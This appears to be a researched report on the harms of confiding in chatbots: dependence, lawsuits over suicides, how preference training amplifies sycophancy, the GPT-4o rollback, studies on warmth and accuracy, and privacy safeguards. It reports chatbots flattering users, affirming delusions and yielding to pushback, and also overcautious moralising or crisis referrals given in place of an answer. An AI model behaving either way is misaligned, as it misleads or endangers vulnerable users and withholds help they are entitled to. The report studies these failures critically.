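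To help people who are becoming dependent, a provider would first have to find them. In the study's tests, language models detected 12 of the 14 signs satisfactorily. They missed every case of the other two, compulsive return and feeling no need to talk to others, which are among the signs a provider would most want to catch. There were only six examples of these two signs combined, so the models may have failed for lack of data. One test message in five contained the sign in question, but the signs are much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. Such monitoring would also add to the scanning that providers already do.

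### When talking to a chatbot helps

The relief people feel after confiding in a chatbot can still be real. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* summarises experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. This helps explain how a chatbot can comfort people without changing how lonely they are a month later. Typing out her fears may help Ruth get to sleep, but she may still have nobody to talk to the next day.

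The evidence of lasting benefit is better for structured programmes than for open-ended chat. The same summary describes mental health programmes that reduced anxiety and improved well-being, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used it for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved by roughly 0.8 standard deviations more among users, about four times the effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

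Therabot differs from a general-purpose assistant in ways that probably matter. Its makers trained it on therapeutic conversations that experts had helped write, and staff monitored what it told people. Therapists who use such methods often question a patient's beliefs instead of endorsing them, so the result is not evidence that agreeing with people helps them. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they are not yet being treated. The trial shows that a carefully supervised chatbot can help people who might otherwise go without care, but not that it works as well as a human therapist.

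*From Reliance to Overreliance* notes that some users of companion chatbots say a chatbot eased their suicidal thoughts. We should take such reports seriously, but a person who got better can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. The same difficulty arises when families say that a chatbot contributed to a death.

### Delusion and suicide

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it. People who have one sometimes ask others whether it could be true, and a friend who hesitates may give them a reason to seek help. A chatbot that agrees removes this check when the person needs it. The chatbot may also be available all night, when someone in a manic episode is awake and their friends are probably asleep.

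Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT harmed its users. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) describes one alleging that ChatGPT fed the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life in 2025. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder claims ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

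Other suits concern attachment more than agreement. One of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is about Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself at 14. His mother alleges that he had come to see a Character.AI persona as a romantic partner and had withdrawn from other activities. A chatbot could encourage such withdrawal without endorsing any false beliefs.

Chat logs are stronger evidence than memory because they record what both sides wrote and when. But they can't show what a person would have done without the chatbot, and lawyers naturally quote the most damaging parts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, says that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. According to Habib, the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived)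 and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count shows how much these ideas dominated the conversations, but not who introduced them, whether ChatGPT challenged Mathias's conclusions, or how far the conversations influenced what he did.

OpenAI disputes that it is responsible. It gave its fullest response in November 2025, in the case brought by the parents of the 16-year-old mentioned earlier, arguing that their son had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In a different kind of case, about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

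These defences vary in strength. If ChatGPT told a boy 100 times to get help, that matters, but less so if other replies in the same conversations undermined the advice. The argument about misuse is weaker still when the alleged misuse is a distressed teenager telling a chatbot how he feels, because a company that offers the public a sympathetic listener can expect this. OpenAI's argument about cause is stronger, because suicide usually has several causes and people already in danger may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

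Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the lawsuits. Many people who come to harm never sue, and some families never see the conversations. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would also take their own lives or become delusional after talking to a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. To measure the risk, researchers would have to compare similar people in similar distress who did and didn't confide in a chatbot. The trials described above had at most about 1,400 participants, far too few to detect a rare catastrophe.

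### Where the lawsuits stand

The number of cases has grown quickly. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had killed themselves. The suits allege the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was too agreeable and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and was reviewing them, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese list of AI incidents that draws on an Associated Press report.

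Many of the private suits against OpenAI now form a single coordinated proceeding in California. It includes 33 suits, among them the Habib case, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib case in October, together with two others about mental health. On 1 December 2026, KQED described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The Garcia case won't decide that question for other companies, because Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle with the family.

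*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state governments have also sued the company, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. The eight states accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. They also cite the products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints don't amount to eight independent investigations.

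The state suits may be easier to win than the families' cases, because a family has to connect particular conversations with a particular death. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and a court could find that it did without deciding why any one person died.

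## Why are chatbots agreeable, and can that change without losing warmth?

Much of a chatbot's agreeableness can come from the way companies train it on people's ratings.

### How ratings turn into agreement

Companies usually refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. People compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score that predicts how much people will like it.
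3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose 100 raters see Ruth's question about reading her husband's messages, with two possible answers. One says she was only protecting herself. The other says her fear was understandable but reading the messages in secret was wrong. Sixty prefer the answer that excuses her. The Bradley-Terry model, a common formula for reward models, converts this 60–40 split into a score difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

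Suppose also that the chatbot originally excuses Ruth 40% of the time, which is odds of 0.67 to 1. Training changes those odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × 0.41)

Here β is how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. Each one-unit increase in β multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Strength of training (β) | Odds of excusing Ruth | Share of replies that excuse her |
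|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 5 | 5.06 | 84% |

Forty of the 100 raters preferred the franker answer, but the most heavily trained chatbot gives it only 16% of the time. A company can get a similar result without further training by having the chatbot draft several answers and send the one with the highest score. With four drafts from the original model, Ruth would get the excuse 87% of the time, because the chatbot sends the excuse whenever at least one draft contains it.

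Evidence that raters favour agreement goes back to 2023, when Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time, as *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) recounts. That finding left open how a bias in the ratings becomes a larger bias in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), and the example above is a simplified version.

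Real answers vary much more than the two in the example, and this matters because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training, a few agreeable answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh many correct ones, even if correct answers score better on average. The effect also depends on the original model. If it almost never agrees that the Earth is flat, training has very little agreement to amplify. Training can probably amplify agreement more in a quarrel like Ruth's, because the original model might take either side.

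Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a mistaken user. In Ruth's case, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the excuse's advantage and keep the chatbot at its original 40%, but it wouldn't lower that figure. The developer also has to know that the user is mistaken, which is much easier to establish about a historical date than about a marriage.

Shapira and colleagues' mathematics implies that training on raters' preferences would make a chatbot franker if raters reliably preferred frank answers. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* therefore seems to go too far in arguing that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because raters can't separate a better answer from a more agreeable one in a simple comparison. But better data may not be enough in practice. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, cite research in which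 even carefully filtered training data produced sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of training gone wrong is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the updated chatbot praised almost any idea and supported even delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of releasing and withdrawing the update. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

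The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People tend to press these buttons soon after reading an answer, so Ruth might give a thumbs-up to one that excuses her long before she finds out how her husband feels.

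OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no test that separated the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the buttons contributed. It is clearer why the company missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions, a decision it later admitted was "the wrong call". Users' approval was a poor safeguard because the model had become too good at pleasing them.

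### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

OpenAI had more trouble retiring a model that people had used for over a year than reversing an update after a few days. In August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026 despite more protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

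The protesters missed a version of GPT-4o that was less extreme than the April update, which had lasted only a few days, but that still tended to validate people. They may have valued the validation, but they may also have liked the model's humour or style, or been used to it. The protests therefore show that people can become attached to a particular model, but not that sycophancy caused the attachment. Vecchione and colleagues include distress after model updates among the harms that develop over weeks of use, which companies miss when they check only single replies.

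The protests also show why making a chatbot less agreeable can cost a company money. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o each day amounted to hundreds of thousands of people, and by then only subscribers could choose it. Since people tend to prefer affirming replies, a company that makes its chatbot franker risks losing customers to one that doesn't. The risk would be smaller if the company could keep the warmth and remove only the unwarranted agreement.

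### Warmer models made more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models seemed warmer.

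The researchers gave the original and warm versions four sets of questions with checkable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and test. The table shows the average increase in the warm versions' error rates.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
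| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

Warmth training raised the error rate on plain questions by about 7.4 points on average, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

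Warm models also agreed more with mistaken users. When the question included a wrong belief, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the mistake, but the warm one expresses sympathy and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

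Most of the warm models did as well as before on broader tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply damaged them, although Llama-8b, the smallest, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, those models made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had smaller and less consistent effects.

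All four tests were about facts, but the researchers also found early signs that warm models affirm users too often when giving personal advice. However, all five models are now old, and companies may use more careful methods than the researchers did to make their products warm.

### Was the warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth was the main cause. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the chatbot's original replies and once with warm rewrites. On the three tests of facts and medical knowledge that the two studies share, accuracy fell by about 6 points on average with either version. They conclude that much of the damage came from training on long, varied conversations that had little in common with the short test questions.

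This is a good reason to doubt results from small models, but it doesn't explain why cold training did no harm in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and all their models were about the size of Llama-8b, the only model in the earlier study to lose general knowledge. For larger models, warmth remains the better explanation, though the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways.

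Shi and colleagues also tried to combine warmth and accuracy by matching tone to subject. They trained three models to be direct about mathematics, professional about medicine, firm with users who wanted agreement and warm with people who needed emotional support. In a test of sycophancy, Llama resisted the user's view in 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%, but it still went along with the user more than 90% of the time. Llama also scored higher on all six measures of empathy, while the other two models' empathy scores were mixed.

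*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made four models warmer and safer but modestly lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge. Safety there meant refusing harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that these models would correct a mistaken user.

### Sympathy without endorsement

Part of the difficulty lies in what researchers count as warmth. The warm style that Ibrahim and colleagues trained included empathy and informal language, but also "validating language". A model that learns to validate a person's feelings may go on to validate their beliefs. The two are different, and a chatbot can do one without the other. Here is how it might answer Ruth's question about her husband's messages:

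"You've had frightening news and hardly anyone to share it with, so I can see why you wanted to know what he was thinking. Reading his messages in secret was still a breach of his trust, though I've only heard your side. What were you hoping to find out, and could you ask him?"

In this reply, the chatbot acknowledges Ruth's fear without calling her traumatised or blaming her husband for it. It then judges what she did, admits that it has only her account, and leaves the next step to her. If she answered, "I need you on my side," the chatbot could acknowledge her hurt again but should not change its judgement. It should reconsider if she said her husband had asked her to check his phone.

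Pulipaka and colleagues make this distinction more precise with two tests. To test for sycophancy, they find the sentence that most favours what the user wants to hear and imagine the reply without it. The reply "You were only protecting yourself" would fail badly, because nothing would be left. To test for coldness, they remove the sympathetic words and ask whether the reply still addresses this particular person. A lecture on the importance of privacy in marriage would fail, because the chatbot could have written it for anyone.

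### How current models score

In September 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues used these tests to score eight models. A language model played the user, sending five messages per conversation and pushing back or repeating a request depending on the chatbot's replies. A different language model scored the conversations, and its scores matched those of human judges about as closely as the judges' scores matched one another. The study used 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy and 110 designed to test how a chatbot handles what people share about themselves.

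With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations. About a third of these failures were severe. Grok mishandled what users had shared in 26% of conversations, while the other seven models did so in at most 5.5%.

The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply, but all eight models became more likely to ignore or distort what users had shared. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of doing so rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. In a third set of instructions, they asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives results for two of the four models that received all three sets.

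| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: mishandled what users shared | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: mishandled what users shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The balanced instructions also cut sycophancy from 55% to 28% in GLM 5.3 and from 42% to 19% in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This is the best evidence that a chatbot can become much less sycophantic without becoming colder. But the researchers wrote these instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so other tests might show less improvement. The balanced instructions also left some sycophancy that the accuracy-first instructions removed.

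The figures don't measure how often chatbots are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, chose ones in which a model had already failed. Comparisons between models and between instructions are more reliable. Companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends, and least common in those about science and technology. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply, usually once the user had pushed back or repeated a request, so a company that tests only first replies would miss most of them.

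### What developers do about it

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written principles against sycophancy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train Claude, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage unhealthy reliance, and to care whether someone who comes to it for emotional support has help elsewhere. Such principles are not enough by themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic April 2025 update.

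OpenAI now also trains and tests its models for conversations with people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, and reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. OpenAI measured the reduction itself, and the percentages don't show how many poor replies remained.

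OpenAI added tests for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions and passes some sensitive conversations to safer models. If users notice the switch, those attached to a particular model may feel its loss just when they are most upset.

Anthropic's own tests show a trade-off like the one in Pulipaka and colleagues' study. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since the previous version, but that the model had become slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

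### Replies to people in crisis

Independent tests have found serious failures in how chatbots reply to people who seem delusional or suicidal. Cao and colleagues cite a study of 38 models by McCoy and colleagues, in which GPT-4o affirmed claims suggesting psychosis 68% of the time. Vecchione and colleagues cite case studies of long conversations in which chatbots falsely presented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages. Someone who already believes that a machine has chosen them for a mission could take such a message as confirmation.

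A sympathetic tone can also hide a dangerous answer. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to signs of delusion or suicidal thinking. In one message, they mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges. A therapy chatbot said it was sorry about the job and answered the question, missing the sign that the user might be suicidal.

Chatbots can also be too cautious. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to difficult medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. Someone who says they are desperate and asks how two drugs interact might need support, but they still need an answer about the drugs.

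These independent results come from older or smaller models, so they can't show how well the newest chatbots respond. Developers' reports suggest newer models aren't always better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were worse in some respects than earlier models at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. Other companies that build apps on these models would have to write their own instructions to get the same protection.

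## When is it warranted to confide in a chatbot and rely on its answer?

Ruth could feel equally sure of a chatbot whether or not it deserves her trust. Research on trust in machines offers some ways to tell whether it does.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed how people rely on automatic systems and argued that trust should match what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, didn't step in when its navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

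Trust should also be specific to the part of a system a person relies on. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how fair and supportive it seemed. Similarly, good advice from a chatbot is poor evidence of how the company behind it treats a user's records.

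Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it. To test this, we can ask whether people would trust a system less if it became less trustworthy. Their example is a program with an attractive screen design. A developer with a large budget may produce both a good design and an accurate model, so people who trust attractive programs will often be right. But if the model became less accurate, the design would look just as good and these people would go on trusting it, so their trust is unwarranted even if nothing ever goes wrong.

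Ruth's trust fails this test if she trusts the chatbot because it is kind. The replies would be just as kind if the company sold her transcripts, and they might sound just as understanding if the advice were bad. A good track record, or a good result from an independent test or an expert's inspection, can warrant trust if an untrustworthy system would probably not have achieved it.

### Five conditions for trusting the provider

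Ruth can't watch what a company does with her words. She would have good grounds for trusting it with them if five conditions held:

- The company keeps little of what she types, and not for long.
- Few people can read it.
- The company uses it only to answer her.
- Outsiders can check that the company does what it promises.
- Breaking those promises would cost the company more than it gained.

The table shows how far the main safeguards available in 2026 meet the first four. The fifth depends mostly on the law.

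| Safeguard | What the company keeps | Who can still read it | Other uses | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked chat (ChatGPT) | As much as before | The company, but not someone who picks up the device | As before | Only that the lock works |
| Temporary chat (ChatGPT) | A copy for up to 30 days, or longer if a court orders it | The company | Safety checks, but not training | No |
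| Training opt-out | Usually as much as before | The company | Safety checks and sometimes ads | No |
| Zero retention (business customers) | Nothing after the reply, apart from some flagged images | The business that built the app | Whatever that business allows | Mostly not |
| Model on the user's own device | Nothing, if the app sends nothing | Anyone who gets into the device | None, if the app sends nothing | Partly |
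| Confidential computing | Nothing after the chat ends | Nobody, if the hardware works as intended | None | Partly |

Locking a ChatGPT conversation keeps it private from people around the user, but not from OpenAI. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that since October 2026 users have been able to move a conversation to a separate area that opens with a four-digit code. This would help Ruth if her husband borrowed her tablet. The lock doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the conversation or whether OpenAI may train on it, and it doesn't erase anything ChatGPT remembered before she locked it.

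Opting out of training rules out that use of a conversation but doesn't delete it. A temporary chat also stays out of the history and memory, and the company promises to delete it, but a court can override that promise. The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI covered temporary chats too, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Ruth couldn't tell from her screen if the company ignored either choice, so she is relying on its word and on the penalties for breaking it.

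Zero retention is a stronger promise, but OpenAI doesn't make it to people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company keeps neither prompts nor replies from eligible businesses that build its models into their own software. It does keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting. Ruth could benefit indirectly by using one of those businesses' apps, but the business might keep everything she typed.

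A serious argument for keeping some record of conversations is that attackers can spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. For this reason, Anthropic decided in 2026 to store business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. It has since said it will let eligible companies hold the data themselves. OpenAI is testing software that looks for such patterns and passes on only the kind of threat and its severity. If that works, a provider could catch more abuse without its staff reading people's conversations.

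A model that runs on Ruth's own phone or laptop doesn't need to send her words anywhere. She can partly check this by turning off the internet and seeing whether it still answers, although an app could send a copy of her words once she reconnects. The Next Web's report on Apple's 2026 developer conference says that Siri, Apple's assistant, handles simple tasks on the device and sends harder ones to servers. The most capable models need far more computing power than a phone has, so Ruth may have to accept worse answers for more privacy.

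### Servers that can prove what they run

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. This doesn't work the same way for a chatbot, because the recipient is a model on the company's servers, which has to read the message to answer it. Confidential computing protects the message by running the model in a sealed part of the server that the company's staff and other software can't see into.

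The most prominent example is Incognito Chat, which Meta announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe how it works:

1. Ruth's phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, runs. Fastly knows who she is but can't read the request, while Meta receives the request without learning who sent it.
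2. Before sending her words, the phone asks the server to prove what code it is running. The server's hardware produces a signed statement that includes a fingerprint of the code, a short string that would change if anyone altered the code.
3. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public record of approved versions. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts her message with a temporary key that it shares only with the sealed area. The model reads the message there and sends back an encrypted reply.
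5. The server wipes the data from its memory.

The proof in step 2 is hard to fake because the hardware signs it with a secret key. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a similar system in which the manufacturer burns these keys into the chips. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), a third party holds the record in step 3, so Meta can't quietly approve a new version that copies messages.

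A matching fingerprint proves which code is running, but someone still has to inspect that code to know whether it is safe, and few users could. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before release. Another firm, NCC Group, spent 115 working days on an earlier feature that summarises messages, and confirmed from the source code that the feature stored nothing. These audits are the kind of evidence Jacovi and colleagues ask for. Trail of Bits found serious flaws, so its audit could evidently have gone badly for Meta, which makes its findings more credible than a promise.

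Some risks remain. Researchers have broken into sealed areas of this kind, including ones built on the AMD technology that Meta uses. Meta and Fastly could also identify users if they worked together. In *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz welcomes the system but calls the public's ability to verify it "still partial". Someone holding Ruth's unlocked phone could also read the chat while it was open.

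Users also lose the conversation when they leave it, so Ruth couldn't have reopened hers three nights later. Christakis had earlier proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive topics, in which a chatbot could remember users while keeping that memory out of the company's advertising and training systems. Meta's version keeps no memory that could reach those systems.

Keeping conversations secret from a chatbot company can also make it harder to hold the company responsible for bad answers. Christakis and Swire point out that many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, and a company that can't read conversations knows much less. If Incognito Chat gave someone dangerous advice, there might be no record on Meta's servers for the person's family to find.

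Other companies use confidential computing more narrowly. Google's Private AI Compute began with suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of recordings, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. Apple has used a similar system since 2024, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of it now runs in Google's data centres. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of the messaging app Signal, runs openly available models in a sealed area, according to Storyboard18's *Moxie Marlinspike launches privacy-first alternative to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's long-term roadmap includes encryption that would prevent even its own staff from reading ChatGPT messages. Until such systems spread to the chatbots most people use, people who confide in those chatbots will still have to rely largely on the company's word.

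### How much a chatbot's approval is worth

None of these safeguards makes an answer more accurate. When the chatbot tells Ruth she was right to read her husband's messages, its approval is evidence of that only if it would probably have disapproved had she been wrong.

Suppose 200 people describe a conflict to a chatbot, and half of them are in the right. Assume the chatbot approves of 90 of those in the right. If it also approves of 51 of those in the wrong, the rate in Cheng and colleagues' Reddit test, then 90 of the 141 people it approves of are in the right. That is about 64%, not much better than the 50% in the whole group. The table compares this chatbot with two others.

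| Chatbot | Approves of people in the right | Approves of people in the wrong | Chance that someone it approves of is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves regardless | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Agreeable | 90% | 51% | 64% |
| Frank | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, uses odds:

odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for people in the right ÷ approval rate for people in the wrong)

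The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.8, for the agreeable chatbot and 9 for the frank one. If Ruth had thought she had a 25% chance of being right, the agreeable chatbot's approval should raise that to 37%, so she should still think she was probably wrong.

Criticism from the agreeable chatbot is more informative. It criticises 10 of the people in the right and 49 of those in the wrong, so someone it criticises has an 83% chance of being in the wrong. Ruth therefore has more reason to pay attention when a chatbot that usually takes her side criticises her.

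These figures are only illustrative, because the 90% is an assumption and the 51% comes from older models and from posts where the top comment had blamed the writer. Asking the same chatbot again adds little evidence, because it will probably make the same mistake. Approval that comes only after Ruth objects is even weaker evidence, since most of the failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests came after the first reply.

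The chatbot also gets only one side of the story, and frankness doesn't solve this. Suppose half of the people in the wrong leave out whatever would show it. The frank chatbot would approve of 90% of them, just as it does of people in the right, and of 10% of the other half. It would then approve of 50 of the 100 people in the wrong, and again only about 64% of the people it approved of would be in the right. People needn't lie for this to happen. Ruth might be thinking about how frightened she was and not mention that her husband had asked her to respect his privacy.

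Besides retelling the story from her husband's side, she can rely less on the chatbot's answer when a mistake would be hard to undo. Leaving him would be much harder to reverse than waiting a few days to tell him about her diagnosis. Checking the chatbot's answers about her disease with her neurologist would show her how reliable they are, but that would justify trusting it only about medicine.

### Whether warnings help

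If people misjudge the risks, it seems sensible to warn them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo watched ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as searching a housing contract and drafting emails. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send names, addresses, social security numbers or certain other details. The panel let the student remove each detail, replace it with a fake one or, in some cases, make it vaguer. It also had shortcuts to ChatGPT's settings for training and memory.

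Without the panel, eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy, and none used the settings. With the panel, nine students tried to send sensitive details. Three of those students removed or disguised everything the panel flagged, five removed or disguised some of it, and one sent everything unchanged. Five students also changed at least one setting.

The panel could also make people less careful about anything it missed. The researchers had deliberately excluded some kinds of sensitive information, such as health and financial details, from the panel's search. Only one student looked for these details and removed them. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected they were there, but did nothing. Another student opted out of training, turned off memory and then stopped disguising details. He reasoned that the company would "lose a lot of money"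 if it broke its promise, so he was relying on its financial incentive rather than on any check that it kept its word.

This was a small observational study. Every student used the panel second, so practice could explain some of the change, and the researchers had supplied the personal details. The study shows that a well-timed prompt can change what people send, but not how often it would when people confide their own troubles. Tools for removing personal details are becoming easier to get. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes one that anyone can download. However, removing names still leaves the story itself, as with OpenAI's filter for its contractors.

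Warnings about sycophancy have done less. As mentioned earlier, neither warning labels nor knowing that a reply came from an AI clearly reduced a sycophantic chatbot's influence. A general warning also can't identify which replies are wrong, so in Lee and See's terms, it may bring someone's overall trust closer to what is warranted without helping them tell a good answer from a bad one. Making the chatbot less likely to approve of people who are in the wrong would probably help more, because its approval would then be better evidence that someone is right, even if they ignore every label.

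### Proposals for legal protection

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" that would keep conversations with a chatbot out of court. Barczentewicz, in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, quotes him as wanting "as much protection as when you talk to" a human doctor or lawyer. The case for this is that people now ask chatbots questions they used to take to professionals, and often can't afford one. If patients need secrecy to speak freely to a doctor, so does someone who can describe the same symptoms only to a chatbot.

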